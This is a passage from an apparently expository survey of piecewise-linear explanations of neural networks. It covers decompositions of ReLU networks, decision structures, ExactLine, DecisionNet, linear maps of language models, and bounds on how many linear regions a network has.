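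Their results show that many pieces can contain very little training data. A network with four hidden layers of 40 units, trained on a credit dataset with 35 features, placed about 7,900 training examples in 7,423 pieces. Of these pieces, 98.2% contained either a single example or examples of only one class. Even with two input features, a network of the same size had 530 pieces for 1,600 training points. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the formulas in such small pieces unreliable. The formulas still describe the network exactly, but one that applies to a single customer is poor evidence about how credit risk works.

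Their remedy is to merge nearby pieces with similar weights and constants into groups. The algorithm then adds any very small group to a larger neighbour and fits a new linear model to the data in each group. On the credit dataset, merging often left just one group, which amounts to an ordinary logistic regression. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models had an average AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the networks. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) On the two-feature dataset, about nine groups remained on average, and AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

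In a case study on mortgage defaults, a network with two hidden layers of five units had 62 pieces, which the algorithm merged into three groups. AUC on test data rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group held 85% of the loans, and its main factors were the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. In the group with the highest default rate, the most important factor was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

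The merged model is no longer an exact decomposition. It also isn't a surrogate in the usual sense, because the last step fits the new formulas to the actual outcomes, not to the network's outputs. Sudjianto and colleagues measure how well the merged models predict, but not how often they agree with the network. A bank could reasonably replace its network with the three formulas, but if it keeps using the network, it cannot assume that the formulas explain the network's decisions.

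### A decision tree for the whole network

Every piece can also be computed without data. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) converts a ReLU network into a typed affine decision structure. This is a decision tree, sometimes with shared branches, that has a linear inequality at each branching point and a linear formula at each end. The conversion runs the network on symbols instead of numbers. At each hidden unit, the tree splits into an "on" branch and an "off" branch, and the calculation continues along both.

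Many branches are impossible, and the program removes them. For example, a network can compute |x - y| as ReLU(x - y) + ReLU(y - x). Whenever the first unit is on, the second must be off, so testing whether x is at least y is enough to choose between the formulas x - y and y - x. For the earlier example network, the tree would test x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 and end in the four formulas of the table.

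Complete trees let us compare two models on every input. Subtracting one tree from another gives a third tree that shows where the models differ and by how much. Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks to output about 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and about 0 when the inputs are both 0 or both 1. The difference tree showed that the networks' outputs were within 0.3 of each other everywhere except in eight small regions near the centre of the input square. When a threshold of 0.5 was used to turn the outputs into class labels, the networks agreed at the centre but disagreed along the borders between the classes, where a small difference in output is enough to change the label.

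This is the check that Dong and colleagues' definition of completeness requires, and it also shows where any violations occur. At worst, the subtraction takes time proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes, and a tree can be exponentially larger than the network it came from. Schlüter and colleagues describe this as trading size for transparency. Their worked examples have only two inputs. Schlüter's dissertation, *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), continues this work with more emphasis on removing impossible and redundant branches. It also draws a network's actual decision boundaries on two-dimensional slices through the input space.

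### Following a straight line through the pieces

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) simplify the problem by considering only the inputs on a line between two points. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every place where the line crosses from one linear piece to another. For each first-layer unit, it computes the unit's value before ReLU at both ends of the line and works out where the value passes through zero. It then splits the line at these crossings and repeats the process on each segment for the next layer.

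On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) in the example network, the value for h1 rises from -1 to 0.5, so it reaches zero two-thirds of the way along, at the switching point used earlier to compute integrated gradients. For a fixed number of layers, the program's worst-case running time is polynomial in the size of the network. It often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

One application was a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance to an oncoming plane and found a stretch where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one and back. Checking a limited number of points along the same line had missed it. They also found positions behind the aircraft and to its left where another plane could cause the network to advise a weak left turn, towards that plane.

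ExactLine also lets users compute integrated gradients scores exactly, because the slopes are constant within each segment. Most users estimate these scores by averaging the slopes at enough points for the scores to add up to nearly the right total. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared such estimates with the exact scores on three image classifiers and found an average error of 24% or 25% for two of them and 45% for the third. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are correct.

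In the same experiments, the pieces were small: the line from a black picture to a test image crossed about 2,600 of them on average in one classifier and 14,000 in another. The short line from an image to a slightly altered copy that the network misclassified also crossed many pieces. Along it, the slopes differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. An exact explanation of one image can therefore be badly wrong for another that looks almost the same.

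### "Why" and "why not" explanations

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, also use the regions to explain individual decisions by networks that control autonomous systems. They take the inequalities that define the input's region and add the conditions under which the chosen action scores higher than every other. They then remove any inequality that the others imply. The remaining conditions describe a set of inputs within that region for which the network chooses the same action.

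To explain why the network did not choose some other action, the algorithm checks whether that action is possible anywhere in the same piece. If it is, the explanation compares the two actions' linear formulas. If not, the algorithm searches other pieces, starting with those whose activation pattern differs in one unit, then in two, and so on. It stops at the first piece where the action is possible and reports the inequalities that separate this piece from the original.

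In the earlier example, a bank approves applicants when f exceeds 0.55. An applicant at (0.2, 0.4) is in the flat piece, where f is always 0.5, so approval is impossible. Switching on h2 alone doesn't help, because f is below 0.5 throughout that piece. Switching on h1 alone gives f = 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 1.5, which can exceed 0.55. The explanation for the rejection is therefore that x1 + x2 is not greater than 1. This is true but would be poor advice, because approval in the new piece requires a sum above 1.025. An applicant who raised the sum to 1.01 would enter that piece and still be rejected.

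The search can also miss the smallest change that would alter the decision, because it counts how many units switch, and a piece that differs in one unit may be further away than one that differs in three. In the worst case the search has to go through every possible pattern, although Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner in practice. They mention an earlier method, PICE, which is feasible only for very small networks because it computes the full decomposition first. A faster, approximate version of PICE gives a lower bound on the probability that an explanation is accurate.

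Woods and colleagues concede that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying", because there can be many inequalities and each may involve every input feature. They have not tested these explanations on users. They suggest instead describing a region by its corners, which gives a minimum and maximum for each feature. This is shorter, but the ranges can include points outside the region. In the example, the triangle where only h2 is on has x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.5. Those ranges also include (0.9, 0.4), which is in a different piece with a different formula. Finding the corners is also impractical with many features, since even a box has 2^D corners in D dimensions.

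### What the exact method requires

All these methods need the network's weights. A customer or regulator who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot record an activation pattern, and would have to use a query-based method such as LIME or OpenAPI.

The explanations also assign weights to the network's input features. This suits credit scoring, where the inputs are quantities such as income and loan size. With images, each weight belongs to a pixel. The weights in the Fashion-MNIST experiments formed recognisable pictures because the clothes are centred and similar in size, but if an object can appear anywhere in a photograph, the weight of one pixel means little by itself.

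Finally, every activation function has to be piecewise linear. The slope of a smooth function such as the sigmoid or tanh changes continuously with its input, so a linear formula that is exact at one point is usually only approximate around it. Chu and colleagues left networks with smooth activations to future work.

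## Approximating networks that are not piecewise linear

An analyst who has the weights of a network with curved activation functions can replace each curve with line segments and decompose the result. For other black boxes, the analyst can train a ReLU network to imitate the outputs and decompose that network. Since 2025, researchers have computed linear maps that reproduce a language model's output, but each map is exact for only one input.

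### Replacing curves with line segments

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. Tanh has the same shape but rises from -1 to 1. ELU outputs z when z is positive and e^z - 1 when z is negative, so it levels off at -1. Far from zero, each curve approaches straight lines called asymptotes.

Dong and colleagues' algorithm starts from the curve's asymptotes. It finds the point where the approximation is furthest from the curve, adds the curve's tangent there, and repeats until it has the chosen number of segments. For the sigmoid, the asymptotes are the horizontal lines at 0 and 1, and the largest gap is 0.5, at z = 0. The tangent there is 0.5 + z/4, which meets the asymptotes at z = -2 and z = 2. This gives three segments and reduces the largest gap to 0.12, at both z = -2 and z = 2. Adding a tangent at each of these points gives five segments and reduces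 the largest gap to 0.04.

Starting from the asymptotes keeps the gap small however large z becomes, so a few segments are enough for the whole number line. Replacing the activation functions while keeping the weights makes the network piecewise linear. The matrix calculation for ReLU networks then gives the linear formula at any input and the region where that formula holds.

### How the error passes through the layers

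A small error in each activation function can still become a large error in the output. Suppose a network has layers f1 and f2, and g1 and g2 are the same layers with line segments. The error after both layers splits into two parts:

f2(f1(x)) - g2(g1(x)) = [f2(f1(x)) - g2(f1(x))] + [g2(f1(x)) - g2(g1(x))].

The first bracket compares the original second layer with its replacement on the same input, so it is at most ε2, the largest error from replacing that layer's curves. The second bracket applies g2 to two inputs that differ by at most ε1, the largest error from the first layer. A layer's Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs, so the second bracket is at most K2·ε1. The total error is therefore at most ε2 + K2·ε1. With a third layer, the bound becomes ε3 + K3·ε2 + K3·K2·ε1.

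Adding segments shrinks every ε, and the constants stay bounded because no tangent is steeper than the steepest part of the curve. The total error therefore falls to zero as the number of segments grows. This guarantee holds for every possible input, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the method meets their definition of completeness for any error limit δ.

The number of segments needed may be large because the layers' Lipschitz constants multiply. If each of five layers adds an error of 0.01 and has a Lipschitz constant of 3, the worst-case bound on the final error is 1.21, though the actual error may be much smaller. Dong and colleagues prove that enough segments exist, but they don't calculate how many their trained networks would need for a given δ.

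### Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST

Dong and colleagues tested the method on networks with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, trained to sort Fashion-MNIST images into ten classes. The table shows their accuracy figures and the largest gap the algorithm leaves between each curve and its segments.

| | Original | 2 segments | 3 segments | 5 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid: accuracy | 88.44% | 86.73% | 88.13% | 88.51% |
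| Sigmoid: largest gap | none | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Tanh: accuracy | 81.48% | 80.44% | 81.48% | 81.59% |
| Tanh: largest gap | none | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| ELU: accuracy | 91.38% | 90.93% | 90.95% | 90.91% |
| ELU: largest gap | none | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

These accuracies compare each network's labels with the true labels, so they do not measure fidelity. The five-segment sigmoid network is slightly more accurate than the original, so the two must label some images differently. The three-segment tanh network has the same accuracy as the original, but two networks that are each wrong on 18.52% of images could disagree on as many as 37%. For ELU, the largest gap shrinks by a factor of seven between two and five segments, while accuracy hardly changes. A better test would report how often the two networks' labels agree and how far apart their scores are.

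The two-segment sigmoid network shows that high accuracy does not guarantee a useful explanation. The sigmoid's asymptotes are parallel, so an approximation made only of them is flat except for a jump from 0 to 1 at z = 0. (The error argument above doesn't cover this case, because a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.) In a network built from such units, every linear formula has a weight of zero for every pixel. The network still classifies 86.73% of the images correctly, but the formulas' weights contain no information about which pixels matter.

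Dong and colleagues also compared heat maps of each pixel's value times its slope. They found the maps for the three- and five-segment approximations extremely similar to the original network's. This comparison is more relevant than accuracy, but it is a visual judgment on a few images.

### Linear approximation networks

An earlier method adapts the segments to each unit. In *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020) measure how curved a trained network's function is by approximating the network with line segments and estimating how many linear regions the approximation needs. They call the approximation a linear approximation neural network (LANN).

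A LANN starts with one segment for each unit, the tangent at zero. The algorithm estimates how each unit's outputs are distributed over the training data and adds tangents where they most reduce the expected error. A unit that stays in the nearly straight middle of its tanh curve may need only one segment, while a unit that ranges over the whole curve gets several. The algorithm stops when the average difference between the LANN's outputs and the original network's falls to a chosen limit, which was 0.1 in the experiments.

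This needs fewer segments than giving every unit the same approximation, but the limit applies to an average over training data. A LANN can therefore differ greatly from the original network on unusual inputs. It also does not meet the completeness definition of Dong and colleagues, whose algorithm controls the largest gap.

Hu and colleagues derive a similar rule for how errors spread, using average slopes instead of Lipschitz constants. In their trained networks, errors in early layers affected the output most because more layers amplified them. Hu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of linear regions. Each layer contributes the total number of segments across its units, minus the number of units, plus 1. The bound is the product of these numbers over all layers, raised to the power of the number of inputs. The two-unit ReLU network from earlier has two segments per unit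 and two inputs, so the bound is (4 − 2 + 1)² = 9, compared with four actual regions.

The training method can greatly change the number of regions. On a toy dataset with two inputs, Hu and colleagues counted 45,772 regions for a tanh network with ordinary training. A penalty on large weights reduced this to 382, and removing the most non-linear units during training reduced it to 182.

### Training a ReLU network as a student

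Dong and colleagues apply the line-segment method only to fully connected networks. For other black boxes they propose distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. If the student is a ReLU network, the analyst can decompose it exactly.

Hu and colleagues had already rejected this approach for their own purpose. Two functions can give similar outputs on a set of data points and differ greatly elsewhere, so imitating outputs on a dataset does not guarantee a good approximation.

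In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network for images, as the teacher and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units as the student. On Fashion-MNIST, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 89.02% to 89.80%, above LeNet's 89.16%. A faithful surrogate would have repeated LeNet's mistakes, so its accuracy would have been the same as LeNet's.

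The student gave the same label as LeNet on 92.82% of the 10,000 test images and a different label on the other 718, so it is not a complete explanation of LeNet. On those 718 images, the student's linear formulas explain a label that LeNet did not give.

It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the match, because Dong and colleagues report no agreement figure for the student trained without LeNet. Given the two networks' accuracies, that student must have agreed with LeNet on at least 78% of the images, and the true figure was probably higher.

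They then compared the distilled student with LIME on 2,000 random test images. The student's label matched LeNet's on 93.45% of them, and LIME's matched on 9.75%, about what random guessing would achieve with ten classes. They conclude that local methods based on sampling tend to fail on high-dimensional data.

The comparison is relevant because a local surrogate should reproduce the prediction it explains. But a result at chance level suggests a problem with how the experiment used LIME. In tests by Chu and colleagues, LIME came close to the network's predictions on one of two Fashion-MNIST tasks. Dong and colleagues mention in the 2021 version, but not in the 2024 article, that LIME worked on super-pixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. LIME's linear model then has one weight per patch, whereas the student has about 218,000 parameters and learned from the full training set.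 A fairer test would compare the student with other global surrogates, or compare both methods on small changes to an image.

Dong and colleagues call distillation a preliminary scheme that does not achieve completeness. Besides the uncontrolled error, they point out that the student needs to perform about as well as the teacher, and that fully connected networks still perform poorly on large-scale data. The method would therefore probably work worse on a modern image model than on LeNet.

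### DecisionNet

Even an exact decomposition has many pieces. For two-class classifiers, Dong and colleagues propose a shorter form, DecisionNet, that keeps only the decision boundary. Each flat part of the boundary is extended across the whole input space, and one hidden unit computes which side of it the input is on. A table built from the training data then gives the label for each combination of sides. If an input produces a combination that isn't in the table, the analyst runs the original network on that input.

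In the earlier example, a bank approves applicants when f exceeds 0.55. The decision boundary passes through only two of the network's four pieces, along the line x1 + 3·x2 = 2.05 in one and x1 + x2 = 1.025 in the other. A DecisionNet with two units is enough, and its table reduces to one rule: approve if x1 + 3·x2 is above 2.05 and x1 + x2 is above 1.025. The rule is shorter than the table of four pieces and gives the correct decision everywhere, but it does not give the score.

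On a toy dataset, a DecisionNet with 15 units matched the 100% accuracy of a ReLU network with 30 hidden units. For T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a DecisionNet with five units matched the 99.80% accuracy of a network with 24 units. Each of the five units still has 784 weights, one per pixel.

DecisionNet is exact only if the analyst has found every part of the boundary. Suppose no applicant in the bank's training data has x2 greater than x1. The analyst then finds only the line x1 + 3·x2 = 2.05, and DecisionNet approves everyone above it. A new applicant at (0.1, 0.8) is above the line, but the network's score for them is 0.5, so the bank would reject them. DecisionNet doesn't refer this case to the network, because earlier applicants were on that side of the line.

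### Linear maps of language models

Language models are usually transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Replacing a transformer's activation functions with line segments would not make it piecewise linear, because its attention and normalisation layers would still multiply and divide functions of the input. Attention layers combine information from different tokens using weights that depend on those tokens, and normalisation layers divide by a measure of their input's size.

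*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses the fact that each of these operations has the form A(x)·x, with a matrix A(x) that depends on the input x. The method runs the model on one text and then freezes every A(x) at its value from that run. For example, the activation function Swish is defined as Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z). At z = 2 the sigmoid factor is 0.881, so freezing it gives the linear function 0.881·z. In attention layers the method freezes the attention weights, and in normalisation layers it freezes the divisor.

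Combining the frozen steps gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the vector the model uses to predict the next token. On Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error was below 10^-13, which is close to the limit of computer arithmetic. The calculation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on a 3-billion-parameter model.

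The tiny error confirms that the algebra and the program are correct, but not that the map explains the model, because infinitely many matrices turn a given non-zero input into the right output. The map's usefulness depends on whether the frozen steps reflect something meaningful about the computation.

Each token's matrix has more than nine million entries in the 3-billion-parameter model, so Golden summarises it by its strongest directions and translates these into words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words include "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and likely next words such as "only". Some other directions have no clear relation to the text. In three pilot examples, Golden used a map from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to alter how models continued other sentences, and each continuation then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. These results are better evidence than the reconstruction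 error that the maps hold meaningful content, though three examples are very few.

### Why the map need not hold nearby

A ReLU network's linear map stays exact for most small changes in the input, because each unit's factor of 1 or 0 stays the same. In a transformer, the factors change continuously with the input. Golden therefore calls the transformer's map "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear, and warns that the correct map for a nearby input can be extremely different.

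The frozen map can even have the wrong slope at the input itself. At z = 2, the frozen Swish has a slope of 0.881, but the true slope is 1.091 because raising z also increases the gate's value. At z = -2, the frozen slope is 0.119 and the true slope is -0.091, so the frozen slope has the wrong sign. For attention, *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) similarly states that the slopes from frozen attention are exact only if the attention weights do not change with the input.

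A tangent approximates small changes better than the frozen map does. For a smooth function with limited curvature, the tangent's error is at most a constant times the square of the distance from the starting point, as *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) notes when approximating a language model's behaviour. If z rises from 2 to 2.1, the tangent to Swish is off by about 0.0002, while the frozen version is off by 0.02. However, the tangent generally needs a constant term. The frozen map has none, so the contributions of the tokens add up exactly to the output. It therefore provides completeness of attributions at one input, but not completeness over the domain.

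Golden argues that the neighbourhood matters less for language models, since text can only take certain values in the embedding space. This is a fair reply to concerns about tiny changes that correspond to no word. But users often want to know what would happen if a word were different, and they can't learn that from the map for the original text. They would have to run the model on the new text and compute another map.

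### Related methods for language models

Other work freezes similar terms and then checks the result by changing the input. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fix the attention weights and activations and split each of the model's internal vectors into parts that always add up to the original, such as one part for each input token. In one test, they gave models false information along with a question and masked the tokens that their method identified as misleading. For one Llama 2 model, the false information had cut accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method, although the earlier method did better for two Qwen models on another dataset. Freezing terms can therefore help find influential words, even though it gives no formula for the effect of changing those words.

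A related approach also makes the individual steps easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, replaces some layers of a language model with more interpretable components trained to approximate them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses such components and freezes the attention weights and normalisation terms, which makes the remaining computation linear. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar method to image-generating transformers. It also stores each replacement component's error on the chosen input and adds it back, so the output for that input does not change. A large stored error would leave much of the output unexplained, even though the output matches the original model's exactly.

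Freezing the attention weights also does not explain why the model attended to those tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining the attention weights in terms of interactions between features.

Researchers can also fit linear models to a transformer's responses to changes. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) describes a linear surrogate with only 32 dimensions that predicts how the output of GPT-2-large shifts when researchers add a small vector at each layer. Within a given context, the surrogate agreed almost perfectly with the model, and agreement improved with model size across the GPT-2 family. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) instead fits a separate map to each group of similar internal vectors. These maps are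 approximate even at the original input, but researchers can measure their error across a neighbourhood.

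## Why a complete explanation tends to be long

A piecewise linear explanation of an entire model has to give the formula for every piece and the conditions that define it. Its length is the number of pieces times the length of each piece's description. Both grow with the number of inputs, and the number of pieces usually grows much faster.

### The largest possible number of pieces

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. With n units and d inputs, these boundaries divide the input space into at most

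1 + n + (n choose 2) + ... + (n choose d)

regions, where (n choose s) is the number of ways to pick s boundaries out of n. The two-unit example network reaches this maximum, since 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Twenty units allow 211 regions for two inputs, 21,700 for five and 616,666 for ten. These are not exotic cases, because boundaries placed at random almost always reach the maximum. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, every combination of on and off can occur, and the formula gives 2^n.

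*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) extends this 1975 formula to deeper networks. The boundaries of later layers can bend, so a unit can switch several times along one straight line. For a network with one input and at least three units in each layer, the maximum number of pieces is exactly (n1 + 1)·(n2 + 1)·...·(nL + 1), where n1 to nL are the widths of the L hidden layers. Five layers of ten units can therefore produce up to 161,051 pieces, compared with 51 for one layer of 50 units.

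For more inputs, they prove an upper bound. It is the sum of the products

(n1 choose j1)·(n2 choose j2)·...·(nL choose jL)

over all lists of whole numbers j1 to jL that meet certain conditions. No j can exceed the number of inputs or the width of its own layer. It also cannot exceed n_k - j_k for any earlier layer k. This last condition reflects the fact that a unit that is off passes nothing on, so an earlier layer with few active units leaves later layers little to divide.

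As a result, narrow layers near the input limit the number of pieces much more than narrow layers near the output. For images with 784 pixels, a network with a layer of 8 units followed by a layer of 2 can have at most 1,013 pieces, but the reverse order allows at most 56. The image networks that Chu and colleagues decomposed used the first order, and their training images fell into 3 to 78 pieces.

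Serra and colleagues also counted the pieces of some trained networks exactly. They expressed each network as linear constraints with an on/off variable for each unit, then used an optimisation program to count all the on/off patterns that images can produce. The networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had only 22 hidden units in two layers. The counts changed with the layer widths in much the same way as the bound.

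### Typical numbers of pieces

Most networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) explains that a deep network approaches the maximum only with very special weights, and that a small random change to those weights drastically reduces the number of pieces.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove a bound on the average number of regions over random weights. For N hidden units and d inputs, with N at least as large as d, a large enough cube of input space contains on average at most

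(T·N)^d / d!

regions per unit of volume. The constant T depends on how steeply the units' values change and how tightly their biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

In a network with one input, a region ends where some unit's value crosses zero. A unit can add many regions only if its value crosses zero many times, which requires either very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. Random weights rarely have these properties, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that ordinary training does not easily produce them.

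The theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so they trained networks with three layers of 32 units on MNIST and counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. Each line crossed roughly 96 regions, about one for each hidden unit, although the maximum for such a network is 33³ = 35,937. They also trained networks of the same size to memorise random labels for points in a plane. These networks began with about 4,608 regions, compared with Serra and colleagues' upper bound of 148 million. Memorising more labels increased the number only by a small factor.

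These numbers are low compared with the maximum, but the number of inputs still appears as an exponent. For ten inputs and one layer of 96 units, the 1975 formula gives about 13 trillion regions, and Hanin and Rolnick expect deep networks with the same number of units to have about as many. For MNIST images, there are more inputs than units, so the theorem's bound becomes 2^96 per unit of volume. This is the number of all possible patterns, so the theorem gives no reduction. The counts along lines and planes therefore do not establish how many pieces these networks have over the full 784-dimensional space.

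In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) define a network's local complexity as the average density of piece boundaries around the data points, after adding small random noise to the biases. They cite earlier experiments in which the number of pieces near the data dropped sharply late in training, while the network became harder to fool with small changes to its inputs. Their own experiments gave similar results. They also prove that networks whose internal layers represent the data in few dimensions have lower local complexity.

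This is encouraging for a surrogate that only has to cover realistic inputs. It helps less with completeness over the whole domain, because boundaries can move away from the data without disappearing.

### Counting and listing the pieces

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six commonly used definitions of a linear region. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) has three regions, two or one, depending on the definition. It has one activation pattern for positive inputs, another for negative inputs and a third at zero, where both units are off. Yet f(x) equals x everywhere, so a single formula describes it.

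Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting is hard under all six definitions. Even for one hidden layer, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No one knows a fast algorithm for that, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

Even with only two hidden layers, deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-complete. This holds for the four definitions of a region that depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere except for a small bump near one corner of a cube for each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. The network therefore has a single region exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

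Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2^n of the true number of pieces for networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues also show that checking whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete for two or more hidden layers, though it is easy for one. These are worst-case results about specially constructed networks. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks, which seem to have fewer pieces, might allow faster algorithms.

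An analyst can still list the pieces of a small network. The algorithm in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) starts with the whole input space as one region and adds the units of the first layer one at a time. With each new unit, it splits every region that the unit's boundary crosses in two. It then repeats the process inside each region for the next layer. This avoids testing the many activation patterns that match no input.

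The running time for listing the regions grows in proportion to the number of regions and the number of inputs. This is hard to reduce by much, since writing out a list takes time proportional to its length. For one layer of random units with eight inputs, Balestriero and LeCun found 8,396 regions with 64 units and 386,566 with 128. These counts presumably cover only a limited part of the input space, because 128 random boundaries divide all of an eight-dimensional space into about 1.5 trillion regions.

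With eight inputs and 128 units, sampling random inputs for the same amount of time found only 35% of the regions. Sampling finds large regions quickly but misses small ones, and the time needed to find the small ones grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Lists built from examples, like those OpenBox and Aletheia produce, can leave out many regions for the same reason.

Each entry in the list can also be long. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all choices of weights, regions have at most 2d flat sides on average, where d is the number of inputs. The bound holds for any width and depth, and the average approaches 2d as the network grows. Each side requires an inequality with d + 1 numbers, as many as the piece's formula has.

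The credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues has 35 inputs and four hidden layers of 40 units, with about 6,400 weights and biases in total. Its training data alone fell into 7,423 pieces. An entry with 70 inequalities and one formula contains 71 × 36 = 2,556 numbers, so an exact list of those pieces at this length would take about 19 million numbers, thousands of times as many as the network has. That list would still omit every piece without a training example.

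### How many pieces a curve needs

Approximating a curved function can require just as many pieces. Line segments that join points on the curve x², as in the earlier example, have a largest error of h²/4, where h is the width of each segment. Lowering each segment by half that amount reduces the largest error to h²/8, the smallest possible for that width. On the interval from 0 to 1, the largest error is then 0.014 with three equal pieces and 0.008 with four, so keeping it within 0.01 takes four pieces.

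Another example is the function x1² + x2² + ... + x10², with each input between 0 and 1 and the same limit of 0.01 on the total error. The errors of the ten terms can all reach their maximum at the same input, so if the limit is split equally, each term can be off by at most 0.001. This takes 12 pieces per axis. The resulting rectangular grid has 12^10 cells, or about 62 billion, and each cell needs its own linear formula.

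A better arrangement of the pieces could reduce this number, but the explanation would still be too long to read. Subtracting a linear formula from a sum of squares leaves the squared distance to some fixed point, minus a constant. If the error is at most 0.01, this squared distance can vary by at most 0.02 within a piece. If the piece is also convex, all of it must lie within √0.02, or about 0.14, of the point in the piece that is closest to the fixed point. A ball of that radius in ten dimensions has a volume of about 8·10^-9, so covering the whole domain takes at least 120 million convex pieces.

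Yet the function is simple, because it is a sum of ten separate terms. An explanation can list 12 pieces for each input, 120 in total. The reader looks up one piece per input and adds the results. The ten lists are identical here, so one list of 12 pieces is enough. A reader who can square a number needs only the original formula. All these descriptions meet the same error limit.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 120 units can compute the additive version exactly. For each input, one unit provides the first slope and eleven others switch on where the slope changes. The network has all 12^10 linear regions inside the domain, so describing each region separately would turn a description with 120 parts into one with about 62 billion.

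The length of a readable explanation therefore depends on the function's structure as well as the accuracy required. The additive description works because each input's effect does not depend on the other inputs. If the function included a term such as x1·x2, the effect of x1 would depend on x2, and the reader would have to consider the two together. An analyst also has to find the structure before using it, which is hard to do from a list of billions of linear formulas.

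### Functions without a short program

The results so far concern lists of linear pieces, but Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, looks for limits on every kind of explanation. Rao measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. There are only 2^(k+1) - 1 programs with at most k bits, so only finitely many functions can have explanations that short.

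Rao's main theorem is that any explanation whose shortest program is clearly shorter than the model's must give a different output from the model on at least one input. The proof is that if the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model, contradicting the assumption that the model's shortest program is longer.

A short explanation's error might still be negligible. Suppose a model computes 2·x1 + 3·x2 plus an extremely irregular term whose size never exceeds a billionth. An exact program has to describe the irregular term, so it could be enormous, but the explanation 2·x1 + 3·x2 is wrong by at most a billionth. Dong and colleagues' definition of completeness accepts this explanation for any δ larger than a billionth.

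Rao derives a minimum error, equal to the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one. If the outputs are real numbers, this minimum is zero, because an incorrect output can be arbitrarily close to the correct one. For a classifier, the result guarantees one wrong label, possibly on an input that never occurs in practice.

Rao's bounds for L-Lipschitz functions, whose steepness is at most L, contain more information. For d inputs between 0 and 1, Rao shows that an explanation with error δ needs at most on the order of

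(L/δ)^d · log(L/δ)

bits. The proof divides the domain into small cubes and stores one output value for each. If L is 1 and the permitted error is 0.05, two inputs take 225 cubes, and ten inputs take about 10^15.

This length is always enough, but a particular function may need far less. Rao also states a lower bound on the error for every L-Lipschitz function. The bound cannot be correct as stated, because a constant function is L-Lipschitz and a very short program computes it exactly.

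A counting argument shows that, for the hardest functions of this kind, the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Suppose the domain is divided into m^d cubes, each with a bump pointing either up or down, which gives 2^(m^d) different functions. If the bumps are taller than δ, no explanation can be within δ of two of these functions, so each function needs its own. There are fewer than 2^(m^d) programs shorter than m^d bits, so at least one function needs a program of m^d bits or more. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, m can be 9, so some functions of ten inputs need at least 9^10 bits, or about 3.5 billion. Other smooth functions of ten inputs have short descriptions, such as the sum of the squared inputs, which can be written in one line.

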